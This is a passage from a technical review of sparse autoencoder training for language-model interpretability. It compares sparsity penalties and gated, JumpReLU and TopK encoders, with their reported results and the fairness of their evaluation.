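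Deleting the weak activations made both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions worse. If the activations had been noise, only the reconstruction should have gotten worse, so some of what the researchers couldn't interpret was useful to the language model.

Another researcher, Lucia Quirke, had trained SAEs with a square-root penalty and noticed fewer of these weak activations. Riggs and Brinkmann compared such SAEs with L1 SAEs across a range of L0 values. The square-root penalty gave better predictions at the same L0, except below an L0 of about 15, where it did worse. The median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43, and the reconstructions came much closer to the right length, as the theory of shrinkage predicts. The square-root SAEs also had more latents that almost never activated, a kind that Anthropic had usually found uninterpretable.

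Taking the square root twice gave worse results than taking it once. Riggs and Brinkmann also suggested √(0.1f), to move the point at which the penalty becomes gentler, but this equals about 0.32√f, so it would have the same effect as lowering λ. Changing the shape of the penalty requires a different exponent or function.

The forum post *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* tried a penalty that comes closer to counting active latents, f/(f + ε) with ε = 0.2. Before multiplication by λ, the penalty is 0.95 for an activation of 4 and 0.98 for an activation of 10. A second penalty applied to latents that activated on fewer than one token in 100,000 and was meant to stop them dying.

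The experimenter trained five SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small and compared them with an L1 SAE that Joseph Bloom had already released. Three of the five had a lower L0 and a lower error than Bloom's SAE. One of those three had an L0 of 13.8, compared with 14.6 for Bloom's, a 30% lower error, and 94 dead latents, compared with 3,777.

With so many more living latents, the new SAE had a large advantage that might have nothing to do with the new sparsity penalty. A reader raised this in the comments, and the experimenter replied with results for each part alone:

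- With the new sparsity penalty but no penalty on rare latents, half or more of the latents could die, and the error was several times higher.
- With L1 and the penalty on rare latents, the error was similar to that of the new SAEs, but L0 was about twice as high.

The second result is better evidence for the new function, because both sides of that comparison had protection against dead latents. It suggests the function can halve L0 at about the same error, though the experimenter gave only this rough summary. A single borrowed L1 SAE isn't enough to locate the L1 frontier.

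### Lowering the exponent during training

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, found a way around the trap near zero. Their penalty is the sum of the latent activations raised to a power p:

penalty = λ(f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + … )

The Lp penalty is the L1 penalty at p = 1 and the square-root penalty at p = 0.5, and it approaches a count of active latents as p approaches zero. In early experiments, runs that started with a low p tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The team therefore kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, so that the latents could learn useful directions, and then lowered it linearly to 0.2 by the end of training. They called this p-annealing.

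Lowering p changes the size of the penalty as well as its shape. When p falls from 1 to 0.2, the contribution from an activation of 0.04 rises from 0.04 to 0.53, while the contribution from an activation of 4 falls from 4 to 1.32. To keep the total penalty steady each time p changes, the trainer computes it on recent batches with the old and new exponents, then multiplies λ by the ratio of the old total to the new one. When the team left λ constant, the penalty was far too weak early on, and the result was worse than using one value of p throughout.

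The team tested the method on two small transformers that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. These models are useful because anyone can compute the state of the board, which gives a list of properties that a good SAE might be expected to find, such as a knight on f3. The team used two scores:

- **Coverage** takes the latent that best detects each property, scores it from 0 to 1 for both false alarms and misses, and averages these scores over all properties.
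- **Board reconstruction** selects latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they signal a property, and measures how well they recover the positions in 1,000 other games.

SAEs trained with p-annealing consistently beat ordinary L1 SAEs on L0, loss recovered and coverage. They had similar coverage to gated SAEs, an encoder design from the same year that needs about 50% more computation, and reduced shrinkage by a similar amount. In chess, however, the gated SAEs recovered more of the model's loss.

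The SAEs still missed much of the information in the activations. The highest coverage any SAE reached for piece positions was 0.48 in chess and 0.52 in Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the correct answers, scored 0.98 and 0.99 on the same activations. The researchers also chose which properties to measure, so a latent that tracked some other real feature of the game would not raise the coverage score.

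### Anthropic's tanh penalty

Anthropic's interpretability team suspected that shrinkage was part of the reason its SAEs recovered less of the language model's loss than it had hoped. In its February 2024 notes, Anthropic described a penalty that would press on faint activations and leave strong ones alone:

penalty for one latent = (A/B) tanh(Bf)

Tanh starts at 0 with a slope of 1 and levels off at 1. For small f, this penalty therefore behaves like L1 with λ = A. For large f, it levels off at A/B, so increasing f further barely raises the penalty. With A = 2 and B = 1, the feature at strength 4 in the earlier example gets an activation of about 3.999.

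SAEs trained this way recovered more of the loss at the same L0, often by a wide margin, which made the penalty a Pareto improvement over L1. But the team then looked at the latents and found them much harder to interpret.

It traced the problem to latents that activated too often. The tanh SAEs had many more of these than the L1 SAEs, and the most frequent were active on over 10% of tokens. L0 doesn't show this because it is an average. Twenty latents that are each active on 10% of tokens add 2 to L0, and so do 2,000 latents that are each active on 0.1% of tokens. The 2,000 latents could each pick out a fairly specific property, while the twenty may be little easier to interpret than the neurons the SAE was supposed to replace.

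The team tried a wide range of values for A and B, along with several small changes to the SAE, but couldn't fix the problem. One theory was that L1 prevents overactive latents because its penalty keeps increasing as activations get stronger. In its simplest form, this theory implies that a large enough tanh penalty would also get rid of them, but it didn't. The team put the idea aside. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn later cited this episode from their own team's work as an example of metrics that had "led [them] astray" until someone inspected the latents.

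The GPT-2 experimenter also tried tanh and saw no overactive latents, but L0 and error were worse than with f/(f + ε). The f/(f + ε) penalty produced seven latents that were active on more than 20% of tokens, including one active on 99%. Some of these had clear meanings, such as a position near the start of a sentence, so a frequent latent isn't always a bad one. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread listed tanh among the "more performant" alternatives to L1, so the team evidently didn't reject it permanently.

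### How strong the evidence is

| Proposal | Model | SAEs trained | L1 baseline | Measures | Independent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning after training (Wright and Sharkey) | Pythia-70M, six layers | 6, each fine-tuned in six ways | The same SAEs, with and without extra training; one value of λ | Error, perplexity, L0, reconstruction length | Rajamanoharan and colleagues also studied shrinkage, but found rescaling insufficient |
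| Square root (Riggs and Brinkmann) | Pythia-70M-deduped, one layer | Several; number not stated | Several values of λ; other tuning not stated | L0, error, prediction loss, reconstruction length | None known |
| f/(f + ε) (*Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity*) | GPT-2 small, mainly one layer | 5 in the main comparison | One SAE from another researcher, not retuned | L0, error, dead latents | None known |
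| Annealed exponent (Karvonen and colleagues) | One chess and one Othello model | Over 500 per game, across four methods | Many values of λ and two widths; one learning rate for all methods | L0, loss recovered, shrinkage, two board scores | None known |
| tanh (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated | Tuning not stated | L0, loss recovered, inspection of latents | One brief test on GPT-2 small, without the overactive latents |

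None of these researchers reported repeating a run with a different random seed, so small differences could be luck. I worry about this least for p-annealing, because its advantage held across hundreds of SAEs and two games. But that result is hardly independent support for the earlier posts, because Wright and Brinkmann both worked on it and Wright ran the first experiments with exponents below 1.

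Every penalty that flattened out gave a better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction than L1 over at least part of the range tested, on several models. There were only a few comparisons among the new penalties. The GPT-2 experimenter compared tanh with f/(f + ε), and Riggs and Brinkmann compared one square root with two. None of these researchers tested the whole set on one model, so the best shape remained unknown. There was much less evidence about how the new penalties affected the latents. The GPT-2 experimenter read a random sample and found them interpretable, but didn't compare them in detail with L1 latents. Anthropic inspected its latents closely and found that they had become worse.

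### The case for informal posts

Anthropic labelled its notes as preliminary, and the GPT-2 experimenter listed the missing comparisons and open questions, so it would be unfair to judge these posts as finished papers. The tanh note also warned other researchers about a failure that might never have appeared in a paper.

Researchers therefore picked up each other's ideas quickly. Anthropic's February notes already discussed Wright and Sharkey's fix, the GPT-2 experimenter adopted Anthropic's tanh penalty, and Karvonen and colleagues cited the tanh and square-root work in their paper. Readers also caught mistakes. One asked why the prediction losses in Riggs and Brinkmann's graphs were so high. The explanation given was partly that the language model does poorly on text that starts mid-document, and partly that the test dataset differed from the one used for training. New graphs with matching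 data soon replaced most of the old ones and showed similar results except at low L0.

In a comment under a later post, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, one of the researchers behind that work argued that improvised training methods have often done surprisingly well in machine learning, provided that the evaluation metrics measure what people care about. The tanh penalty did not meet that condition, because it improved the metrics but made the latents harder to read.

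Informality can also cause people to overlook a good method. In January 2025 Anthropic published changes to its training setup without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, other researchers mostly ignored the changes until someone outside the company tried the method and found that it worked.

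## April to July 2024: gated and thresholded encoders

The fixes from early 2024 changed the penalty or adjusted a finished SAE, but left the basic encoder in place. An encoder determines whether each latent is active and estimates how strong each active latent is. A ReLU does both with one number, so an L1 penalty that turns latents off more often also weakens the ones that stay on. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published two designs that separate these tasks: the gated SAE in April 2024 and the JumpReLU SAE in July.

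### Why one ReLU does both jobs badly

In the first version of their gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary latent. When its feature is present, the encoder's readings average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the feature is absent, interference from other features produces readings that average 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

A ReLU with its cutoff at 0 gives the correct strength when the feature is present, but it also activates the latent on half of the tokens where the feature is absent. Moving the cutoff to 1 reduces that share to about 16% and misses only about 2% of the tokens where the feature is present. But a ReLU measures strength from its cutoff, so an input of 2 now gives an output of 1. Doubling the output corrects that value but distorts others, turning 1.5 into 1 and 3 into 4.

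Deciding whether a feature is present and measuring its strength require different numbers. If the cutoff is 1 but the encoder measures strength from 0, readings of 1.5, 2 and 3 come out unchanged and everything below 1 becomes zero. The researchers had not tested this toy model against real activations, and they expected real features to be present much less than half the time, as the model assumes.

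### The gated SAE

A gated SAE computes two values for each latent. Write w for the latent's encoder weights and b for the decoder's offset, as before:

p = w·(x − b) + c

q = s × w·(x − b) + m

The gate is open if p is above zero. The magnitude path then supplies the strength, so the latent's activation is

f = H(p) × ReLU(q)

where H is a step function, equal to 1 for positive inputs and 0 for the rest. The trainer learns the scale s, which is always positive, and the two offsets c and m separately for each latent.

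Both paths use the same weights w. Because of this weight tying, a gated SAE needs only two more numbers per latent than an ordinary one. With separate weights, the whole SAE would be about 50% larger.

The loss has three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂) + … ) + ‖x − x̂′‖²

The first loss term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the gate's values, which does not affect the magnitude path's scale and offset. The third is the auxiliary term, the error of a second reconstruction, x̂′, which the decoder makes from the gate's positive values instead of the latent activations.

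Without the auxiliary term, the gates would all close. The reconstruction error gives the gate's offset c no gradient, because a step function is flat on both sides of its jump, and the penalty only lowers c. The auxiliary term counteracts the penalty because the gate's values can only make a good reconstruction if the right gates are open. In effect, it trains the gate as an ordinary L1 SAE, which is a reasonable way to learn which latents should be active even though it gets their strengths wrong.

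The auxiliary term treats the decoder as frozen, so it can change the gate but not the decoder directions. The penalty makes the gate's values too low, and a decoder that learned from both reconstructions would partly adapt to them. The design is meant to keep that bias out of the decoder.

In the one-latent example from the discussion of shrinkage, the feature has strength 4 and λ = 2. The gate is trained on the same loss as an ordinary L1 SAE, so it reaches the same value, p = 3. The L1 SAE would output that 3. The gated SAE uses it only to open the gate, and the magnitude path, whose output isn't penalized, gives the correct 4. Offsets of c = −1 and m = 0 with s = 1 produce this result. With the same settings, a feature at strength 1.2 also opens the gate (p = 0.2) and is output as 1.2, while one at 0.8 leaves the gate closed.

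Running the decoder twice increases the compute for each training step by about 50%. Total training time rises by much less, because generating the language model's activations or reading them from disk often takes most of that time.

### About half as many active latents

The final version of *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, covers three language models. GELU-1L is a one-layer model that allows the closest comparison with the work of Bricken and colleagues. The other two, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, are open models with billions of parameters. In these, the team trained SAEs on the residual stream, on MLP outputs and inside the attention layers, at five depths in Pythia and four in Gemma.

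The team's main finding was that at many sites a gated SAE recovers the same share of the language model's loss with half as many active latents. The paper lists its individual runs, so readers can check this by pairing SAEs that recovered nearly the same share:

| Site | Ordinary SAE: L0 | Loss recovered | Gated SAE: L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B layer 20, residual stream | 27.8 | 97.15% | 12.3 | 97.14% |
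| Gemma-7B layer 20, MLP output | 56.8 | 87.23% | 24.4 | 87.81% |
| Gemma-7B layer 20, attention | 32.6 | 85.95% | 14.8 | 85.85% |
| Pythia-2.8B layer 4, residual stream | 28.1 | 98.67% | 16.2 | 98.83% |
| Pythia-2.8B layer 16, MLP output | 29.0 | 72.83% | 16.1 | 72.62% |
| Pythia-2.8B layer 4, attention | 62.1 | 90.96% | 24.7 | 90.94% |

In these pairs, the gated SAE needed 40% to 58% as many latents as the ordinary one. Dead latents don't explain the difference, since at least 88% of latents were alive in each of the twelve SAEs.

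The main text calls gated SAEs a Pareto improvement at every site tested, but an appendix reports one exception among the residual-stream and MLP sites in Gemma-7B.

Gated SAEs also had almost no shrinkage. The team measured shrinkage by finding the number that every reconstruction should be divided by to minimise the error. If an SAE always returned 3 where the right answer was 4, that number would be 0.75. An SAE that neither shrinks nor inflates its reconstructions scores 1. The ordinary SAE scored 0.88 and the gated one 0.997 in the table's first row, and they scored 0.80 and 1.003 in the third.

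### Where the improvement comes from

A gated SAE differs from an ordinary one in several ways, so the team tested the effects of removing or changing parts of it, using neuron activations from GELU-1L. Letting the auxiliary term train the decoder gave worse reconstructions at the same L0, as expected from the argument for freezing the decoder in that term. Removing the scale s made results slightly worse. So did giving the two paths separate weights, even though an SAE with separate weights can represent everything that a tied one can.

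The paper concludes that every key part was "necessary for strong performance". That is too strong for the scale s, whose removal cost little.

Another experiment tested whether gated SAEs perform better than L1 SAEs only because they avoid shrinkage. The team took trained L1 SAEs, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's strength. This resembles Wright and Sharkey's repair and produces an SAE of exactly the gated form. It removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap with gated SAEs, so most of their advantage must come from better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both.

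To judge the decoders separately, the team replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a search algorithm that selects latents for each activation step by step and adjusts their strengths as it goes. It is too slow for ordinary use, but it gives a rough upper limit on how well any encoder could do with a given decoder.

By this measure the best gated decoder was only slightly better than the best ordinary one. The best ordinary decoder came from an SAE with an L0 of about 100, much higher than the best gated SAE's. Even when the algorithm could use only about 10 latents per activation, decoders from SAEs trained at an L0 of 100 did better than those trained at about 10. An L1 SAE with a light penalty can therefore learn a list of directions nearly as good as a gated SAE's. It seems to lack an encoder that can pick a few of them well, since the gap between the encoder and the search algorithm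 was much smaller for gated SAEs.

### The human study

The tanh penalty had shown that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretable latents. The team therefore asked its own members and colleagues, all of whom had interpreted SAE latents before, to rate 342 randomly chosen latents from the two larger models. Raters looked at text that activated each latent, wrote an explanation if they could find one, and rated whether the latent was interpretable as "yes", "maybe" or "no". They didn't know which kind of SAE each latent came from.

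With the answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, gated latents averaged 0.13 higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26). A test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = 0.06, so the team claimed only that the two kinds were similarly interpretable. Nearly all of the difference came from MLP outputs, where gated latents scored 0.40 higher. On the residual stream they scored 0.07 lower, a difference well within the range of chance. There was also some evidence that raters differed in generosity.

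The study is good evidence against a collapse in interpretability like the one Anthropic saw with tanh, at least for typical latents. It can't show whether gated latents are more useful. The researchers warned that a latent people can explain may not matter to the language model's computation.

### What a fair comparison needs

The team trained both the ordinary and the gated SAEs, so the result depends on how well it trained them. When the first version of the paper appeared, an OpenAI researcher publicly asked whether the team had tried a range of learning rates for both methods, and how wide the SAEs were. That version listed different learning rates for the two methods but no widths.

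The team replied, and later wrote in the final paper, that it had searched for the best learning rate for the ordinary SAE on GELU-1L. It found 0.0003 and used that rate for every gated SAE, so on GELU-1L the ordinary SAE was better tuned than the gated one. On Pythia and Gemma, the team had rescaled the ordinary SAE's reconstruction error, so that rate no longer applied to it. The team tried 0.001 and 0.00075 instead, noticed no difference in the Pareto frontier, and did not search further.

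The two learning rates were so close together that the search was narrow, and the individual runs suggest that chance also affected the results. On Gemma's residual stream at layer 20, two ordinary SAEs had the same λ and different learning rates. The one with the higher rate ended with 3% of its latents alive and recovered 91% of the loss, while the other had 36% alive and recovered 96%. In another such pair at layer 13, the higher rate left more latents alive, 65% compared with 26%. One run at each setting is not enough to separate the effect of the learning rate from chance. The paper has no error bars on these curves because repeating the runs would have cost too much.

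A few settings appear more than once in the published results. Three gated SAEs at layer 20 had L0 values between 28.0 and 29.3 and recovered 98.5% to 98.6% of the loss. Two ordinary SAEs on that layer's MLP outputs were less consistent, with L0 values of 68 and 76 and 53% and 66% of their latents alive. These are too few runs to measure the noise, but they suggest that gated training was more consistent.

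A gated SAE takes 50% more compute to train than an ordinary SAE of the same width, so the team gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents, usually 196,608 against 131,072. Comparing at equal compute shows which method uses training compute better, while comparing at equal width, which Gao and colleagues prefer, shows which makes better use of a given number of latents. On GELU-1L, the gated SAE did better in both comparisons, and its lead was larger at equal width.

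However, extra latents help only if they stay alive. On Gemma's residual stream at layer 27, only 1% to 3% of the ordinary SAEs' latents (about 2,000 to 6,000) were alive, compared with about 37,000 to 44,000 latents in the gated SAEs. The gated SAEs recovered 82% to 90% of the loss, while the ordinary SAEs recovered 39% to 62%. The older training method failed at that site, but this is little evidence of how an L1 SAE with few dead latents would have done. The team's baseline used the 2023 approach of resampling dead latents. Anthropic's April method, which left fewer than 1% of latents dead in Anthropic's own tests, came out in the same month as the gated paper's first version.

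Readers also objected to loss recovered because its reference point, replacing an activation with zeros, does so much damage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues agreed that this was a poor choice, but noted that a better one would only change the numbers on the vertical axis, not the order of the methods at any one site.

The percentage of loss recovered can mislead when comparing SAEs at different sites. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, one gated SAE on the residual stream recovered 99.3% of the loss, and another on the MLP outputs recovered 76.4%. Yet the first raised the language model's loss by 0.21, about twenty times the second's 0.011. The percentage is measured relative to the harm from replacing the activations with zeros, which is much greater on the residual stream than on the MLP outputs.

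At the attention site in layer 27, the score was meaningless. An ordinary SAE with an L0 of 0.0 "recovered" 121% of the loss. The team used text that differed from Gemma's training data, and the model predicted that text better when it received this layer's average attention output instead of the real one.

In the discussion, a reader, Sam Marks, also found an error in the formula for measuring shrinkage, which the team corrected without changing its conclusion. The final version also lists widths, learning rates and raw losses for the SAEs on the frontiers. The team couldn't release its training code, though, so anyone repeating the comparison had to work from the pseudo-code.

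### Why a tied gate is a threshold

Weight tying has a useful mathematical consequence. Both paths of a gated SAE start from the same quantity, w·(x − b). Call it u. The gate is open when

u + c > 0

Multiplying by s, which is positive, and adding m to both sides gives

su + m > m − sc

The left side is q, the magnitude path's value, so the gate is open exactly when q exceeds a fixed threshold, θ = m − sc. The encoder can therefore compute q alone, output it if it exceeds θ, and output zero otherwise. In the one-latent example, with c = −1, m = 0 and s = 1, the threshold is 1.

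This function is called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z × H(z − θ)

Here z is the encoder's raw output for a latent. With θ = 1, an output of 0.99 becomes 0, while 1.01 stays 1.01 and 3 stays 3. A ReLU with its offset lowered by 1 has the same cutoff but turns those three values into 0, 0.01 and 2. If θ is zero, JumpReLU is an ordinary ReLU. (A tied gate can also produce a negative θ, but the ReLU in the magnitude path then removes the negative values anyway.)

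The function is older than SAEs for language models. It got its name in 2019 from work on defending neural networks against adversarial attacks, and an earlier version appeared in 2015 under the name TRec.

In the spring of 2024, Glen Taggart independently brought the idea to SAEs in a design called ProLU. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, ProLU also used a jump and produced early improvements, but had a different loss and didn't address the problems of the L1 penalty. They wrote that Taggart's results made them more confident in their own. Gao and colleagues later found that ProLU reconstructed less accurately than gated SAEs at the same sparsity. Since the two encoders are so similar, the difference probably comes mostly from how each method trains its thresholds and other weights.

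### Training a threshold directly

Once a gate is only a threshold, the auxiliary term and the second pass through the decoder look like a roundabout way of choosing one number per latent. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, got rid of both. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold θ for each latent and uses the loss that researchers had wanted from the beginning:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

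This is the fixed cost per active latent from the earlier comparison of penalties, which causes no shrinkage.

This loss has no useful gradient for the threshold θ, because on any single token the loss is flat except where it jumps. For example, if the encoder's output on a token is 1.01, raising θ from 0.90 to 0.95 changes nothing, but raising it past 1.01 switches the latent off all at once.

Averaged over all tokens, however, the loss changes smoothly, because a small rise in the threshold switches the latent off on a small fraction of tokens. The slope of the average loss is

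slope = p(θ) × (C − λ)

where p(θ) is the probability density of encoder outputs at the threshold, and C is the average increase in squared error when the latent switches off there. If C is larger than λ, the latent is worth more than it costs, and training lowers the threshold to keep it active more often. If C is smaller, training raises the threshold.

With a single latent and a decoder direction of length 1, switching the latent off at the threshold θ adds θ² to the error. The threshold therefore settles where θ² = λ, the same cutoff as with the fixed penalty in the earlier comparison.

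To estimate the slope from a batch of tokens, the team uses a straight-through estimator. The forward pass uses the real JumpReLU, jump included. When the trainer computes gradients, it replaces the slopes with respect to θ, which are zero almost everywhere, with invented ones:

- For the latent's activation, the slope is −θ/ε if the encoder's output is within ε/2 of the threshold, and 0 otherwise.
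- For the count of active latents, it is −1/ε in the same window, and 0 otherwise.

The bandwidth ε sets the width of the window. For example, with θ = 1, λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 tokens might have ten encoder outputs in the window from 0.95 to 1.05, five on each side of the threshold.

1. On the five tokens just below the threshold, the latent is off and the reconstruction is short by about 1. The error contributes 2 and the penalty −0.5, for a total of 1.5 each.
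2. On the five just above it, the latent is on and the reconstruction is right. The error contributes nothing, leaving −0.5 each.
3. The other 990 tokens contribute nothing.
4. The sum is 5. Dividing by the number of tokens times ε, which is 100, gives a slope of 0.05.

The slope is positive, so training lowers the threshold. Lowering it is correct because switching the latent off would add 1 to the error and reduce the penalty by only 0.5.

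The team proved that using the invented slopes amounts to estimating the true slope of the average loss with a standard statistical method, kernel density estimation. As is usual with this method, the window's width, ε, is a compromise. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because it contains few tokens, while a wide one biases it by including tokens too far from the threshold to be relevant. After trying several values, the team set both ε and the starting thresholds to 0.001, for activations scaled to an average squared length of 1. It found that these defaults carried over well to other models and layers, and that changing the shape of the window made little difference.

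In a gated SAE, the L1 penalty still affects the shared encoder weights. JumpReLU removes this remaining influence because the count of active latents gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so all the other weights are trained only to reconstruct.

The same technique works for other losses with jumps. To train an SAE to a chosen sparsity, the team replaced the penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)². On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this brought L0 close to each target, with about the same tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy as before.

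### Results on Gemma 2 9B

The team compared JumpReLU SAEs with gated SAEs and TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. It trained all of them on Gemma 2 9B, a newer open model, at three sites in each of three layers. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. This time the team plotted the raw increase in the language model's loss instead of loss recovered.

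At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than gated SAEs and at least as accurately as TopK SAEs, often slightly more so. The team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" on existing methods, partly because it was more efficient to train. It needs neither the gated SAE's auxiliary term nor the partial sorting that TopK requires.

Gated and JumpReLU encoders can represent the same functions, so JumpReLU's lead over gated SAEs must come from its training. The comparison used SAEs of equal width, so the gated SAEs did worse despite using more compute per step.

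The methods were tuned less evenly. All of them used a learning rate of 0.00007, and the paper reports no separate search for each one. The team also chose a low momentum setting for the optimiser partly because it slightly improved JumpReLU's results. JumpReLU's lead over TopK was small, so tuning the learning rate separately for each method might have changed it.

The gated SAEs did benefit from one of Anthropic's changes. With the original gated loss, around 40% of latents were dead at layer 20 despite resampling. The team then multiplied each gate value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, as Anthropic's April recipe does, and unfroze the decoder in the auxiliary term. After that, the team no longer needed resampling, and the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. Freezing the decoder had helped in the earlier ablation, so whether it helps depends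 on the penalty.

The published results cover one language model. The team said early experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results, but didn't include them.

### Latents that are active too often

JumpReLU SAEs, like TopK SAEs, had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. The researchers found that these latents tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser SAEs. They always made up less than 0.06% of the total, or at most 78 latents in an SAE of this width.

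Even so, 78 latents each active on half of all tokens would add 39 to L0, which was below 100 in the SAEs the team examined. Gated SAEs lacked these extremely frequent latents but had more latents active on between 1% and 10% of tokens. If latents are counted as frequent when they are active on more than 1% of tokens, instead of 10%, gated SAEs sometimes had more of them than JumpReLU SAEs.

Two interpretability studies found little difference between JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs. In one, five people gave similar ratings to latents from all three designs. Each person rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, 405 latents in all, without knowing which design it came from.

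In the second, automated study, Gemini Flash, a Google language model, read passages that activated a latent and wrote an explanation of it. It then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the latent would activate on each token. The team did this for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and measured the correlation between predicted and real activations. JumpReLU latents scored slightly higher on average than gated ones, but scores varied much more within each design than between the two. A JumpReLU SAE with random weights scored far lower, though still clearly above zero.

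The automated test was fairly lenient because it tested predictions on the same passages that Gemini Flash had used to write the explanations. An explanation that fitted those passages but failed on new text would still have scored well.

Both studies chose latents at random, so neither could show much about the high-frequency ones. The human raters saw 135 JumpReLU latents. If 0.06% of latents are high-frequency, the expected number in that sample is 0.08, so the raters probably saw none. The finding that the designs are equally interpretable therefore applies to typical latents, and not to the small group of far more active latents where the known problem lies.

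The team thought that changing the loss might reduce the number of these high-frequency latents. It also said that removing them might bring JumpReLU's results back down towards those of gated SAEs, in which case gated SAEs may already be close to the best tradeoff available without them.

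## June to December 2024: fixing the number of active latents

Nearly all the designs so far control L0 only indirectly, through a penalty. In June 2024, a month before the JumpReLU paper, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a way to set it directly. The trainer chooses a number k, and the encoder activates exactly k latents on every token.

### The TopK encoder

A TopK encoder computes one number for each latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder stays the same, and the loss is only the reconstruction error:

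f = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Df + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

A sparsity penalty is unnecessary here because L0 is k regardless of how strongly the active latents fire. Omitting the penalty also avoids the shrinkage it causes.

Gao and colleagues tested trained SAEs for shrinkage. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for latent strengths that gave a better reconstruction. For ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the better strengths tended to be higher than the encoder's, as expected if the penalty shrinks them. For TopK SAEs, they were as likely to be lower as higher. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so TopK must also lead to better directions or a better choice of latents.

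TopK is closely related to JumpReLU, because keeping the k largest outputs on a token is the same as applying a threshold just below the kth largest. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and uses it on every token, while TopK sets a new threshold for each token and applies it to all latents.

TopK can keep a negative output. In the earlier worked example, the encoder's outputs for the first token were 2, −1 and −1, so with k = 2, TopK would keep the 2 and one of the negative numbers, which would add 1 to the squared error. Gao and colleagues prevent this by applying a ReLU after the selection. The ReLU made no visible difference, because the k largest outputs of a wide SAE are almost always positive.

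### An older method for images

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, had used the same selection to learn features from images of handwritten digits and toys. They also proved when it picks the right latents. Suppose that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, that k features are present, with strengths between z₁ (the largest) and zₖ (the smallest), and that no two directions overlap by more than μ. The selection is then certain to be correct if

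kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

Interference can change any output by at most kμz₁, so the weakest present feature gives an output of at least zₖ − kμz₁, and an absent feature gives at most kμz₁. The condition ensures that the first bound is at least as large as the second.

The condition for this guarantee is too strict for SAEs on language models. With k = 32 and features of equal strength, the guarantee holds only if every overlap is below about 0.016. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and by the Welch bound, a geometric result, any 32,768 directions in that space include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.036. The encoder may still choose well, because the proof assumes the worst case, in which all the interference adds up.

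Makhzani and Frey also ran into dead latents. When k was small, the network assigned a few units to groups of similar images early in training and then kept strengthening those units, while the others got no gradient. To prevent this, they started with k at 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

### TopK against the other encoders

Gao and colleagues compared four designs at a width of 32,768 latents. At the same L0, TopK SAEs had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU and ProLU SAEs and about the same error as gated ones. With 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, splicing in a TopK SAE raised the model's prediction loss less than any of the other designs did at the same L0.

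The team then held L0 at 128 and varied the width. Error fell faster with width for TopK than for ReLU, so TopK's advantage grew. Only TopK can set L0 to exactly 128, so the team estimated the other designs' values by interpolating between SAEs with nearby L0 values. At this L0, TopK SAEs also did less damage to the language model's predictions than other SAEs with the same reconstruction error.

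The baselines were tuned more heavily than those in the gated SAE paper. On GPT-2 small, the team tried four learning rates and five values of λ for the ReLU SAEs, and three learning rates and five values of λ for the gated ones. The baselines also had a similar number of dead latents to the TopK SAEs, or fewer, so dead latents don't explain TopK's lead. Anthropic soon found that TopK and gated SAEs performed about equally, and both clearly better than its standard SAE.

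The team also tested whether simple token patterns could describe when a latent activates. An automatic method wrote a description of each latent, such as a short phrase in which one word can vary. Recall, the share of real activations that the descriptions predicted, was over 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. Precision, the share of predicted activations that really occurred, was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the ReLU figure. The team attributes the higher recall to TopK removing weak, spurious activations. The method can only express simple token patterns, and the published comparison is with ReLU SAEs, not gated ones.

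TopK spread quickly. *Llama Scope* (2024), for example, used it for SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

### Scaling laws

Because k fixes L0 exactly, Gao and colleagues could vary width and sparsity separately and fit a formula to the results. For SAEs on GPT-4 with n latents, trained until the error stopped improving, the normalised error was about

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

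The formula gives these values:

| Width | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Making the SAE 16 times wider cuts the error by 23% at k = 32 and by 29% at k = 128, so extra width helps more when more latents are active.

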